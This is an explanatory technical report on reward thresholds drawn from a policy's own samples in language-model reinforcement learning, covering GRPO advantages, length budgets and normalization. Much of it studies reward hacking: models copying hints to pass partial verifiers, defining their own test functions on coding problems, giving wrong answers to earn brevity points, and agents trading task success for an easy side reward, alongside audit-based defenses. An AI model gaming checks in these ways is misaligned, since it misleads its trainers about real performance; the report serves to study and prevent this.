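# Reward thresholds computed from a policy's own samples: do they resist exploitation or invite it?

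## What is a reward threshold computed from a policy's own samples?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable. Some designs use a fixed threshold to decide what counts as a high score, such as a pass mark or a limit of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Many recent designs take the threshold from the model's own answers, using, for instance, their average score or the length of the shortest correct one. An own-sample threshold is a bar, baseline or target computed in this way.

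Researchers call the model in training a policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Training changes this distribution, so it can also change a reward threshold computed from the policy's own responses and used to judge them.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a math problem. The policy generates several responses, which differ because it samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A reward function then scores each response. This function may be a rule that compares the final answer with a known solution, or a reward model, which is a second neural network that estimates how good people would find the response. The algorithm uses the scores to compute an advantage for each response, a positive or negative number that determines how far the update raises or lowers that response's probability.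 The updated policy generates the responses in the next round.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, says that the version called R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. The reward came entirely from rules that scored responses for correct answers and correct format. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

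To turn a score into an advantage, an algorithm needs a baseline: an estimate of what the policy would ordinarily score on that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra network to predict it, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of K responses to one prompt and uses the group's own mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

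A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its reward, m the mean of the K rewards and s their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

If three answers in a group of eight are correct, and a correct answer gets reward 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of such right-or-wrong rewards as √(k(K − k))/K for k correct answers out of K, which is √15/8, or about 0.484, in this case. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, so a gain for one answer is always matched by losses elsewhere in the group. If seven of the eight answers had been correct, the wrong one would get −2.65 and each correct one only +0.38, less than a third of what a correct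 answer gets in the first group.

Each response also contributes an eighth of the mean that it has to beat, which is harmless when the mean is only subtracted. Bay and Yearick show that r_i − m equals (K − 1)/K times the gap between r_i and the mean of the *other* responses, so including a response in its own baseline only shrinks the step a little. When a reward depends only on the response that earns it, subtracting the others' mean leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it less noisy. Neither result covers the division by s, which changes what training maximizes, or rewards that depend on the rest of the group.

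### Why designers let the bar move

Prompts differ in difficulty, so a single fixed threshold suits few of them. Length limits are the clearest example. Designers reward brevity because reasoning models often write far more than they need to, but hard problems take longer to solve. *The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on teaching a reasoning model to stop sooner, measured this on 3,000 stored problems with eight attempts each. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on the easy problems and 7,365 on the hard ones. Under one global length limit, all eight attempts received the same score on roughly 52% of the problems. When that happens, every r_i equals m, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Setting a separate limit for each problem, at the 30th percentile of its correct answers' lengths, cut the share to about 1%.

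That evidence concerns the signal available before training. The same paper's comparison of trained policies gave a different result. On a set of competition problems, a global length penalty shortened the reasoning by 5.9%, while the best per-problem budget shortened it by 4.5% but had higher accuracy (0.830 against 0.803). The trained budgets followed a more elaborate schedule than the 30th-percentile rule, so this result does not rule out per-problem limits in general, but it does show that a stronger signal does not necessarily produce a better policy.

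A threshold computed from the policy's samples is also noisy, because the samples are. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, treat the group mean as an estimate of the policy's true success rate on the prompt. This estimate is correct on average over all groups. But groups with no correct answer produce no update, and on hard prompts the means of the remaining groups are too high on average. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, any group of eight containing a success has a mean of at least 12.5%, so every correct answer in that group exceeds the baseline by less than it should.

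The other reason to use a moving threshold is that a fixed one stops being a useful training signal once the policy has passed it. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem outside language models in *Ranked Reward*, where they trained a program to pack boxes into the smallest possible bin. The program had no opponent of its own strength, as it would when learning a two-player game by playing itself, so they had it compete against its own recent scores. It earned +1 for beating the 75th percentile of its last 250 scores and −1 for falling short. Perfect packings always earned +1. Other ties with the threshold earned +1 or −1 at random, because a guaranteed +1 would have let the program collect rewards without improving. On ten-item problems, thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles all beat training on the raw score. Laterre and colleagues recommend the method for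 problems of similar difficulty, because when easy and hard problems share one buffer, a good packing of an awkward set of boxes can rank badly.

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes that weakness, but a threshold computed this way can also give no signal when every response in the group earns the same reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, a policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers in a group right 43% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Length can provide some signal in the all-correct groups, since eight correct answers rarely have the same length.

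### Three questions that sort the designs

*Where do the samples come from?* GRPO uses the current group, and Ranked Reward uses a buffer of recent outputs. A frozen reference policy, meaning a fixed copy of the model, usually from before training, is the remaining source. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, have the reference policy answer each prompt in advance and score its answers. The reward for a new response y to a prompt x is then

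R_q(x, y) = Pr[R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y)], with y′ drawn from the reference policy,

which is the share of reference answers that score no higher than y. A response that matches or beats 90 of 100 reference answers gets 0.9. This is a percentile reward, and since the reference answers stay fixed, nothing the policy writes during training can shift the scale. Any part of a reward with that property is an anchor. A percentile reward also has a ceiling of 1, however extreme the raw score, which bears on how much an exploit can earn.

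Methods differ in how they turn the samples into a threshold. GRPO uses the group's mean reward and measures each response's distance from it in standard deviations. *ERR+* (2026) does the same with length, on the reasoning that a group's average length indicates how difficult the prompt is. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the length of the shortest correct answer as the target for the whole group, while *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median length of the correct answers. Both are self-calibrated budgets, meaning length targets set by the policy's own correct responses. Both tend to fall as the policy learns to write less, an effect Zheng and colleagues call a "self-tightening curriculum". Ranked Reward uses a percentile. *TTRL* (2025), a method for training without known solutions, uses the majority answer, giving a response 1 if its answer is the most common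 in the group and 0 otherwise. Some designs rank the responses directly instead of computing a summary statistic. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), for example, rewards a piece of long-form writing according to how it compares with others written for the same query.

The choice of statistic matters because one response can shift some statistics more easily than others. One unusually short correct answer lowers the minimum length for the whole group. If one of nine lengths changes, the median can move no further than a neighbouring value, however extreme the new length is. A majority answer may not change until a single vote changes the outcome, and then every reward in the group can flip at once.

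*Does the update credit a response for moving the threshold?* Under the ShorterBetter reward, a correct answer earns a fixed amount, which we can set at 1, minus 0.001 for every token by which its length differs from the target. Suppose a group holds four correct answers of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. The target is 400, the length of the shortest, so the rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and their average is 0.7. If the 400-token answer had been 700 tokens long, the target would have been 600. That answer's reward would have dropped to 0.9, and the other three would each have gained 0.2 with no change to their text.

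Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, call a response's effect on the other responses' rewards an externality. They calculate the weight an update gives it, which is +1 if the update follows the true gradient of the group's expected average reward, 0 if it uses no group baseline, and −1/(K − 1) under GRPO's mean subtraction. Two training runs with the same reward formula can therefore push the policy in different directions. If the threshold comes from a frozen reference policy, the responses don't move it, so there is no such effect to weight. If it comes from a buffer, a weak response lowers the threshold mainly for later rounds, and an update based only on the current reward doesn't count that benefit.

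### Exploiting the reward, and gaining from the bar

The score used in training is a proxy reward: it stands in for what the designer wants and may differ from it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal criterion for when that difference is dangerous. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) for the average of the reward the designer really has in mind. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

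J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but on the true reward the first scores 1 and the second scores 2. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal can occur between robots that either clean a room or leave it.

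Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may act at random, as language models do, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any reward used on a language model is therefore hackable in theory, and the useful question is whether training reaches the bad policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to that question, under which hacking has occurred when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

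An exploit here is a kind of response that scores high on the proxy and low on what the designer wants. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. A model trained on correctness alone, when asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, worked through the problem and reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered 1, in eight tokens. It had learned to take the brevity point, which it could always get. The 200-token limit was fixed, so the error lay in the reward itself, which gave a point for brevity whether or not the answer was right.

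A policy can also gain reward when the threshold moves, which is a separate failure that requires no such error. In the example of the four correct answers, the group's average reward rose from 0.7 to 0.825 when the shortest answer grew from 400 to 700 tokens. The checker made no mistake and the token counts were accurate. The answers were longer on average and no more correct, so the reward rose only because the threshold became easier to meet.

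Skalse's criterion does not capture this directly, because it assumes that the proxy is a fixed function, whereas here the reward for a response depends on what else the policy wrote. Fixing the threshold separates the two cases. With the threshold fixed at 400 tokens, the lengthened group averages 0.625, which is a loss, whereas it showed a gain under the moving threshold. The eight-token wrong answer still earns its brevity point, so fixing the threshold would not prevent that exploit. Similarly, rewarding brevity only in correct answers would not affect the lengthened group, whose four answers were all already correct. The two failures can also occur together. Under a majority reward, when a policy's samples agree on a wrong answer, their agreement both moves the threshold and makes the reward favor that answer.

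## Does comparing a response with its group stop an exploit from spreading?

Comparing responses within a group does not stop an exploit from spreading. An exploit that scores higher than honest responses gets a positive advantage in every group that contains both, however common it has become. This argument assumes that each reward depends only on the response that earns it, as with a check against a known answer, so it doesn't apply when a reward depends on the whole group, the case that Gao and colleagues analyze.

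### Why the group mean cancels out

An update moves the policy's parameters along the sum of A_i ∇log π(y_i | x) over the group, where π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. Suppose the algorithm subtracts a number b from the reward, and b does not depend on y. On average, the subtracted part contributes

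E[b ∇log π(y | x)] = b Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x)/π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0,

with both sums running over all possible responses. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise all of them together, and the same bonus or penalty for every response has no effect on average.

The mean reward of the other K − 1 responses can serve as b because the policy samples them independently of y. Using the full group mean, which includes y's own reward, only scales the step by (K − 1)/K, and adjusting the learning rate can offset that factor (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

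Training with the group mean subtracted therefore optimizes the same average proxy reward as training with no baseline. If an exploit raises that average, both versions learn it, so subtracting the mean neither creates the exploit nor prevents it. *ViRA* (2026) notes that dividing by the group's standard deviation, however, biases the estimate, because the divisor depends on every response in the group, including the one it rescales.

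### Following one exploit

Suppose a share p of the responses to a prompt use an exploit, and each of these earns Δ more than an honest response, which earns h. If the group has the same shares, its mean is h + pΔ. The exploit's centered advantage, meaning its reward minus the mean, is

(h + Δ) − (h + pΔ) = (1 − p)Δ,

and an honest response gets −pΔ. The variance of the rewards is p(1 − p)Δ², so the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives the exploit a normalized advantage of

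(1 − p)Δ / (Δ√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p),

and an honest response gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The reward gap Δ has cancelled. An exploit worth 0.01 more than honest work gets the same normalized advantage as one worth 10 more, which matters when a reward includes small bonus terms. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for k passing responses in a group of K, √((K − k)/k).

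| Share using the exploit | Exploit, centered | Exploit, normalized | Honest response, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875Δ | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1/2 | 0.5Δ | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7/8 | 0.125Δ | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A newly found exploit gets the largest advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that in groups of 16, a lone passing response gets an advantage of 3.87, while a pass in a group where half the responses pass gets 1, although the verifier (the program that checks answers) gave both the same reward. The paper also distinguishes passes based on reasoning from those based on something else, such as a lucky guess. GRPO treats both kinds alike, so the first response that games the check on a hard problem gets as large an advantage as a first genuine solution would.

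The advantage per response shrinks as the exploit spreads, but more responses then carry it. To see the net effect, treat the choice between exploiting and answering honestly as one adjustable number z, the log-odds of exploiting. An exploiting response contributes its advantage times (1 − p) to the update of z, and an honest one contributes its advantage times −p. The expected change is proportional to

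p · (1 − p) · (1 − p)Δ + (1 − p) · (−p) · (−pΔ) = p(1 − p)Δ.

With normalized advantages it is √(p(1 − p)). Both expressions are positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the comparison never favors honest responses at any share in that range. This is a simplification, because a real model's responses share parameters. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of the same form for GRPO and identifies it with the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type becomes more common when its payoff exceeds the population's average.

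Without other influences, the share p of responses that use the exploit stays constant only at 0 and 1. At p = 0, the policy never samples the exploit, so it cannot learn it. At p = 1, every response uses the exploit, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The exploit's advantage therefore disappears only when no honest responses are left, and the prompt's reward then cannot move the policy back toward them.

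When 7/8 of responses use the exploit, 34% of groups of eight contain only exploits and produce no update. If a group contains exactly one honest response, that response gets −2.65, so honest responses are penalized most when they are rarest. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) restores a signal in unanimous groups by giving every pass +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other responses, but this rule would reward every response in a group of eight successful exploits.

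Many training setups also penalize the policy for drifting from a reference policy, which can limit an exploit's spread but does not remove the incentive to use it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that wherever GRPO's repeated updates settle, the policy's success rate is higher than the reference policy's. Success here means whatever the reward counts as success, including any exploit it rewards.

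### Exploits that score the same as correct answers

A pass-or-fail check usually gives a successful exploit the same reward as a correct answer, so Δ is zero between those two kinds. They get equal advantages, and the outcome depends on how an update to one response changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work this out for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Write q for the share of accepted responses that are exploits, and s_H, s_G and s_N for the directions in parameter space that make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more probable. When training follows the exact gradient, q grows if and only if

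(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct responses. This can happen when the exploit is an easier version of the same behavior. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so as an exploit grows, this term tends to promote further growth. A sufficiently negative first term can still reverse that growth.

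Moya and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The model first learned from examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% were exploits and 40% were failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

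Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, responses and verifier labels in the training record would have looked the same if every accepted response had been correct, so no one could have detected the problem from that record. When they added a correction based on true correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted responses, the model reached 95.2% correct.

Random verifier errors do much less damage. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the outcome depends on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses falls toward zero, and errors only slow the fall. In their GRPO experiments on Python programming tasks with artificial noise, learning turned into unlearning when J fell below zero. But this analysis assumes the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response. An exploit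 is a wrong response that passes nearly every time, so the verifier accepts it about as often as a correct answer, even if it rejects almost all other mistakes.

### Bias in the groups that produce an update

The title *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* seems to contradict the cancellation argument, but Yang and colleagues find the bias only after excluding groups with all passes or all failures, which produce no update. If p now stands for the policy's pass rate, the average baseline in the remaining groups is

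(p − p^K) / (1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K).

With eight responses per group, this comes to 14.9% for a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time and 85.1% for one that it solves 95% of the time. The baseline is therefore too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones, and the error is zero only at a pass rate of 50%. A correct answer to the hard problem gets an average centered advantage of 0.83, where the true pass rate would give 0.95, and a wrong answer to the easy problem gets −0.83 instead of −0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. With the true pass rate, the correct answer to the hard problem would then get 4.36, but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

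None of this turns the expected centered update for a prompt toward or away from an exploit. The excluded groups would have contributed zero, so leaving them out makes the average update larger without changing its direction. The weights on different prompts and responses do change.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that compares each group's pass rate with a running estimate of the policy's pass rate across batches. It gives more weight to correct answers on unusually hard prompts and to wrong answers on unusually easy ones. Adding it to GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for the 8B model. On the hardest problems in the MATH500 benchmark, the 4B model gained 3.4 points. With a fixed threshold of 0.4 instead of the running estimate, the 4B model still achieved most of its average gain, reaching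 48.1%.

These results are about accuracy when the checks are mostly reliable. If a check has a loophole, the correction would also amplify the exploit, because an exploit that passes on a hard prompt looks exactly like a rare correct answer.

### How one inflated score shifts the others

A reward model can score one response far outside the range of the rest. If seven honest responses score 1 through 7, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so the best gets a normalized advantage of +1.5 and the worst −1.5. Adding an exploit that scores 36 raises the mean to 8 and the standard deviation to 10.7. The exploit then gets an advantage of +2.61, the best honest response −0.09 and the worst −0.65. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes how extreme reward-model scores shrink the other responses' advantages toward zero or give them the wrong sign.

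The shift in the mean cancels over many groups, for the reason given earlier, but in a single update it lowers the probability of the honest responses that share a group with the exploit. The effect of the larger standard deviation does not cancel. It shrinks the gap between the best and worst honest responses from 3.0 to 0.56, so the policy learns less about which honest responses are better.

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that discounting a suspicious response after advantages are computed doesn't undo its effect on the rest of the group. If seven responses score 0 and one scores any positive amount, each of the seven gets an advantage of −0.38. Multiplying the eighth response's advantage by a reliability of 0.01 doesn't change the other seven. STAR-GRPO instead applies the reliability weights before it estimates the group's center and spread, and it uses an estimator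 that extreme values affect less. In the same example, this limits the magnitude of the advantage to 0.01 for the suspicious response and 0.0014 for each of the others. A response's reliability depends on a second score, and it drops when the training score exceeds the second score by an unusual margin.

The first test used a faulty connection between the policy and the reward model. The two models number their tokens differently, but the connection passed the policy's token numbers across unchanged, so the reward model scored different text from what the policy had written. GRPO on this faulty score raised it from −1.89 to 9.64, and by step 235 the average response length had reached the 2,048-token limit. Under STAR-GRPO, the faulty score ended at −0.57, while the score of the properly decoded text rose from 3.12 to 4.90.

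That comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the reliability weights, because STAR-GRPO trained on the proper score. Tian and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO on the proper score, and it gained more than STAR-GRPO (3.24 against 1.78) with much shorter responses. Each method was run once, and the runs averaged the loss over tokens differently, but in this setting the change of score is enough to explain why the exploit disappeared.

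The second test is more informative because both methods optimized the same score. Qwen3-4B answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against a list of criteria. STAR-GRPO also obtained a score from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did not see the criteria, and used it only to set reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training, served as an independent judge. It gave the STAR-GRPO model an average score of 0.317 and the GRPO model 0.271, even though the training grader scored the STAR-GRPO model slightly lower (0.549 against 0.564). With the weighting, the share of criteria that the training grader credited but the independent judge did not fell from 24.6% to 22.0%, so most of the unearned credit remained.

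### Penalizing the exploits that an audit catches

If a stronger check is impractical to run on every response, a trainer can use it to audit some of the passing ones and lower the reward of any exploit it finds. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how group comparison changes the effect of that penalty.

They prove that no normalized advantage can exceed (K − 1)/√K in absolute value. For a group of eight this is 2.47, slightly below the 2.65 in the table because their standard deviation divides by K − 1. The bound limits how much an exploit can gain from an extreme score, but it also limits how far a penalty can lower an exploit's advantage. As the reward of one caught exploit goes to minus infinity, its advantage approaches −(K − 1)/√K, and the advantage of every other response, including any exploit the audit missed, approaches +1/√K.

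One of their examples has a group of four exploits with reward 1.2 and four failures with reward 0.2. Without an audit, each exploit gets an advantage of +0.94 and each failure −0.94. Suppose the trainer audits 28% of passing responses at random and enlarges the penalty to compensate for those it doesn't check, giving a caught exploit a reward of −5.94. If the audit catches one of the four, that exploit's advantage is −2.42, but the other three still get +0.59 each, more than the +0.17 for each failure. Averaged over the number of exploits the audit might catch, the total advantage on exploits stays slightly positive. If the trainer instead audits the whole group and gives every exploit a reward of −0.8, each exploit gets an advantage of −0.94 and each failure +0.94.

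An audit that catches every exploit still has no effect on a group made up entirely of exploits. If all eight responses get the same penalty, their rewards are equal again and every advantage is zero. A group comparison can only favor some responses over others, so it cannot lower the probability of a behavior that all of them share.

Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, where an exploit's advantage is largest. They set the reward for a caught exploit as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass is above it. If a caught exploit got the same reward as a failure, it would have no negative advantage in a group where everything else failed.

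They tested the method on LeetCode programming problems with Qwen3-4B, starting from a checkpoint at which 24.2% of responses were exploits. The exploits defined their own test function, which the grader ran instead of the real tests. The share of exploits rose to 53.4% over 40 more steps of ordinary GRPO. Auditing up to a third of the passing responses, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, brought the share close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When groups were audited in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, the share ended between 36% and 52%. The targeted audits also used about half as many checks, because the budget shrank as passing exploits disappeared.

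Targeted audits worked only with the heavier penalty. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left an exploit rate of 0.04% with that penalty, but 46.4% when a caught exploit got the same reward as a failure. Targeted audits also failed in both runs when the budget covered only a tenth of the passing responses, leaving exploit rates of 40% and 45%. In a second environment, where the model solved arithmetic puzzles and could rewrite the target number, the final exploit rate was 0.08% with targeted audits and 50.1% with random group audits.

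Li and colleagues added up the average advantages on exploits at each run's starting checkpoint. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether training would suppress the exploit in 33 of 39 runs. The size of the total predicted outcomes less reliably. One audit rule made the total more negative than a simpler rule did, yet its run ended with 47.8% exploits, compared with 31.3% for the simpler rule. The researchers used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and assumed that the stronger check had no loopholes.

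## When does dividing by the group's spread reward the wrong thing?

Dividing by the group's standard deviation rewards the wrong thing when the responses in a group are about equally correct and the reward also contains a side term. Common side terms score length, format or, for agents, how well the model predicts its next observation. Designers give these terms small weights so that correctness comes first. In a group with no difference in correctness, the division cancels the weight and the side term alone determines the update.

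### How the weight cancels

Suppose every response in a group has the same correctness score c, and the reward is r_i = c + w·s_i, where s_i is the side score and w its weight. If the side scores have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, the rewards have mean c + w·s̄ and standard deviation w·σ. The advantage is then

A_i = (c + w·s_i − c − w·s̄) / (w·σ) = (s_i − s̄) / σ.

The weight w cancels out. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on length budgets, derives the same result for all-correct and all-wrong groups.

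Take four wrong answers that differ only in length, with a side score of minus one for every thousand tokens.

| Length in tokens | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.001 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05 | −0.0001 | +1.34 |
| 200 | −0.10 | −0.0002 | +0.45 |
| 300 | −0.15 | −0.0003 | −0.45 |
| 400 | −0.20 | −0.0004 | −1.34 |

Both weights give the policy the same incentive to fail in fewer tokens. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the shortest answer would get +0.075 at the larger weight and +0.00015 at the smaller one. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this rarely helps. With a constant of 0.000001, the advantages at w = 0.001 shrink by only about 1%, and halving them would take a w of about 0.00001.

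If the 400-token answer had been correct, then at w = 0.001 it would get +1.73 and the three wrong answers would get about −0.58 each, differing from one another by less than 0.001. The harm therefore depends on how often a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. A plain right-or-wrong reward gives these groups no update, but a side term gives them full-strength updates. Those updates may at least push in a direction the designer wanted, such as brevity, when every answer is correct, but they can only reinforce wrong answers when every answer is wrong.

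### Agents that learned to predict and stopped succeeding

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this on agents, mostly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An episode lasted up to 50 steps and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a rule checked the prediction. The side reward was 0.1 times the change in the prediction score since the previous step. The intermediate scores cancel when these changes are added up, so the side reward could shift an episode's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

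That limit gave no protection, because the implementation normalized individual steps. It pooled the steps of four episodes, up to 200 values. When all four episodes failed, the steps differed only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by the pool's standard deviation turned differences of about 0.1 into advantages of 5 to 9.

A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34.4% by training step 25, then fell to zero by step 85. By the end, its predictions were perfect, but every episode ran to the step limit without succeeding. Familiar states are easier to predict, so the agent drifted toward them and failed more often. This produced more groups in which every episode failed, which strengthened the incentive to predict accurately.

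All eleven runs that kept this reward and the ordinary division collapsed, except those in a synthetic environment where the model barely learned anything. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave advantages of similar size, with no trend, and final success rates of 1% or less. The cancellation is only approximate here because the invalid-action penalty also contributes to the spread, and Wang did not log each term's share. But runs with the penalty and without the prediction reward did not collapse.

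These are the final results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 games:

| Training setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, ordinary GRPO (three runs) | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Prediction reward, ordinary GRPO (two runs) | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-failure groups dropped | 40.7% |
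| Prediction reward, normalized separately (two runs) | 27.9%, 32.1% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still added no measurable improvement. Each figure from a run that didn't collapse has a margin of error of roughly eight points, not counting variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps mean little.

Timing also mattered. When the prediction reward was phased out early, while success was still rising, the agent scored 40.1% in the tests run during training. Phasing it out slowly failed, as expected from the algebra, because shrinking the weight changes almost nothing until it is nearly zero. Removing the division 70 steps after the collapse also failed. The agent scored zero on all eleven later tests because it no longer produced any successes for the update to reinforce.

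To separate the effect of amplification from that of exploitation, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline in the same tests, but it never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise therefore slows learning, but an amplified score may dominate learning completely if the agent can control it.

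Across algorithms, the damage also depended on dividing by the group's spread. A method that kept this division collapsed. Three methods without it did not, though Wang ran each only once: proximal policy optimization, a method that only subtracts the other responses' mean, and one that divides by the spread of the whole batch. The damage did not require exact ties within groups. On WebShop, a shopping simulation with graded scores, the baseline reached 60.4%, the prediction reward cut this to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%.

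Wang also moved the prediction task out of the reward and into a separate training loss. The 4-billion-parameter model then reached 52% to 69%, but shuffled or random prediction targets worked at least as well in matched runs. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs with the true targets still collapsed.

### A filter that keeps the groups it should drop

One defense is to discard unanimous groups before the update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to drop groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then samples new prompts to refill the batch. The open-source training library verl lets users choose which score the filter checks. If they choose total reward instead of correctness, four wrong answers of different lengths get different scores, so the filter keeps the group.

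Yu (2026) measured the effect of that choice in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*. Each answer received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3, and each group had five answers. Yu calls advantages from side-term differences among failures "phantom advantages". The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at about 71.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained for 40 steps. Yu later repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems. The first row gives the mean of four runs, and every other entry is a single run.

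| Model and normalization | No filter | Filter on total reward | Filter on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B on GSM8K, with division | 8.0% | 4.0% | 75.4% |
| 1.5B on GSM8K, no division | 71.8% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| 7B on MATH, with division | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| 7B on MATH, no division | 67.5% | 63.9% | 66.5% |

Filtering on the total reward was no better than no filter. While training was still healthy, the total-reward filter dropped about 2 of the 32 groups in a batch, whereas the correctness filter dropped 16 to 24. The total-reward filter dropped all 32 only after the collapse, once every answer was identical.

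These runs imitated the filter by setting advantages to zero. Yu also used verl's DAPO trainer, which actually deletes groups and refills the batch, and changed only the score the filter checked. When the filter checked total reward, accuracy ended at 16.0%, the average answer shrank from 266 to 14 tokens, and the trainer never refilled the batch. When it checked correctness, accuracy ended at 76.3% and the trainer refilled the batch at 29 of the 40 steps. The first run triggered no warnings, so the missing refills were the visible clue.

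A length weight of 0.1 did not prevent the collapse either. The behavior that the side term favored mattered more. When Yu rewarded the *longest* wrong answers, or wrong answers in the right format, no run collapsed within 40 steps. A policy can pad an answer and still get it right, which is usually impossible with a one-token answer. Each variant had only one run per filter setting, so these results don't establish that such rewards are safe over longer training.

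Problem difficulty mattered more than model size. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed on MATH. On GSM8K, it already solved 91.3% of the problems, and its batches contained at most one all-failure group out of 32, so the division had little to amplify.

### Removing the division

The remedies change different parts of the calculation. This table shows how each one affects the shortest of the four answers in the worked example, with w = 0.001, and then the same answers if all four had been correct.

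| Method | Advantage if all four are wrong | Advantage if all four are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| No division | +0.00015 | +0.00015 |
| Each reward normalized separately | +0.0013 | +0.0013 |
| Unanimous groups dropped | no update | no update |
| Side reward for correct answers only | 0 | +1.34 |

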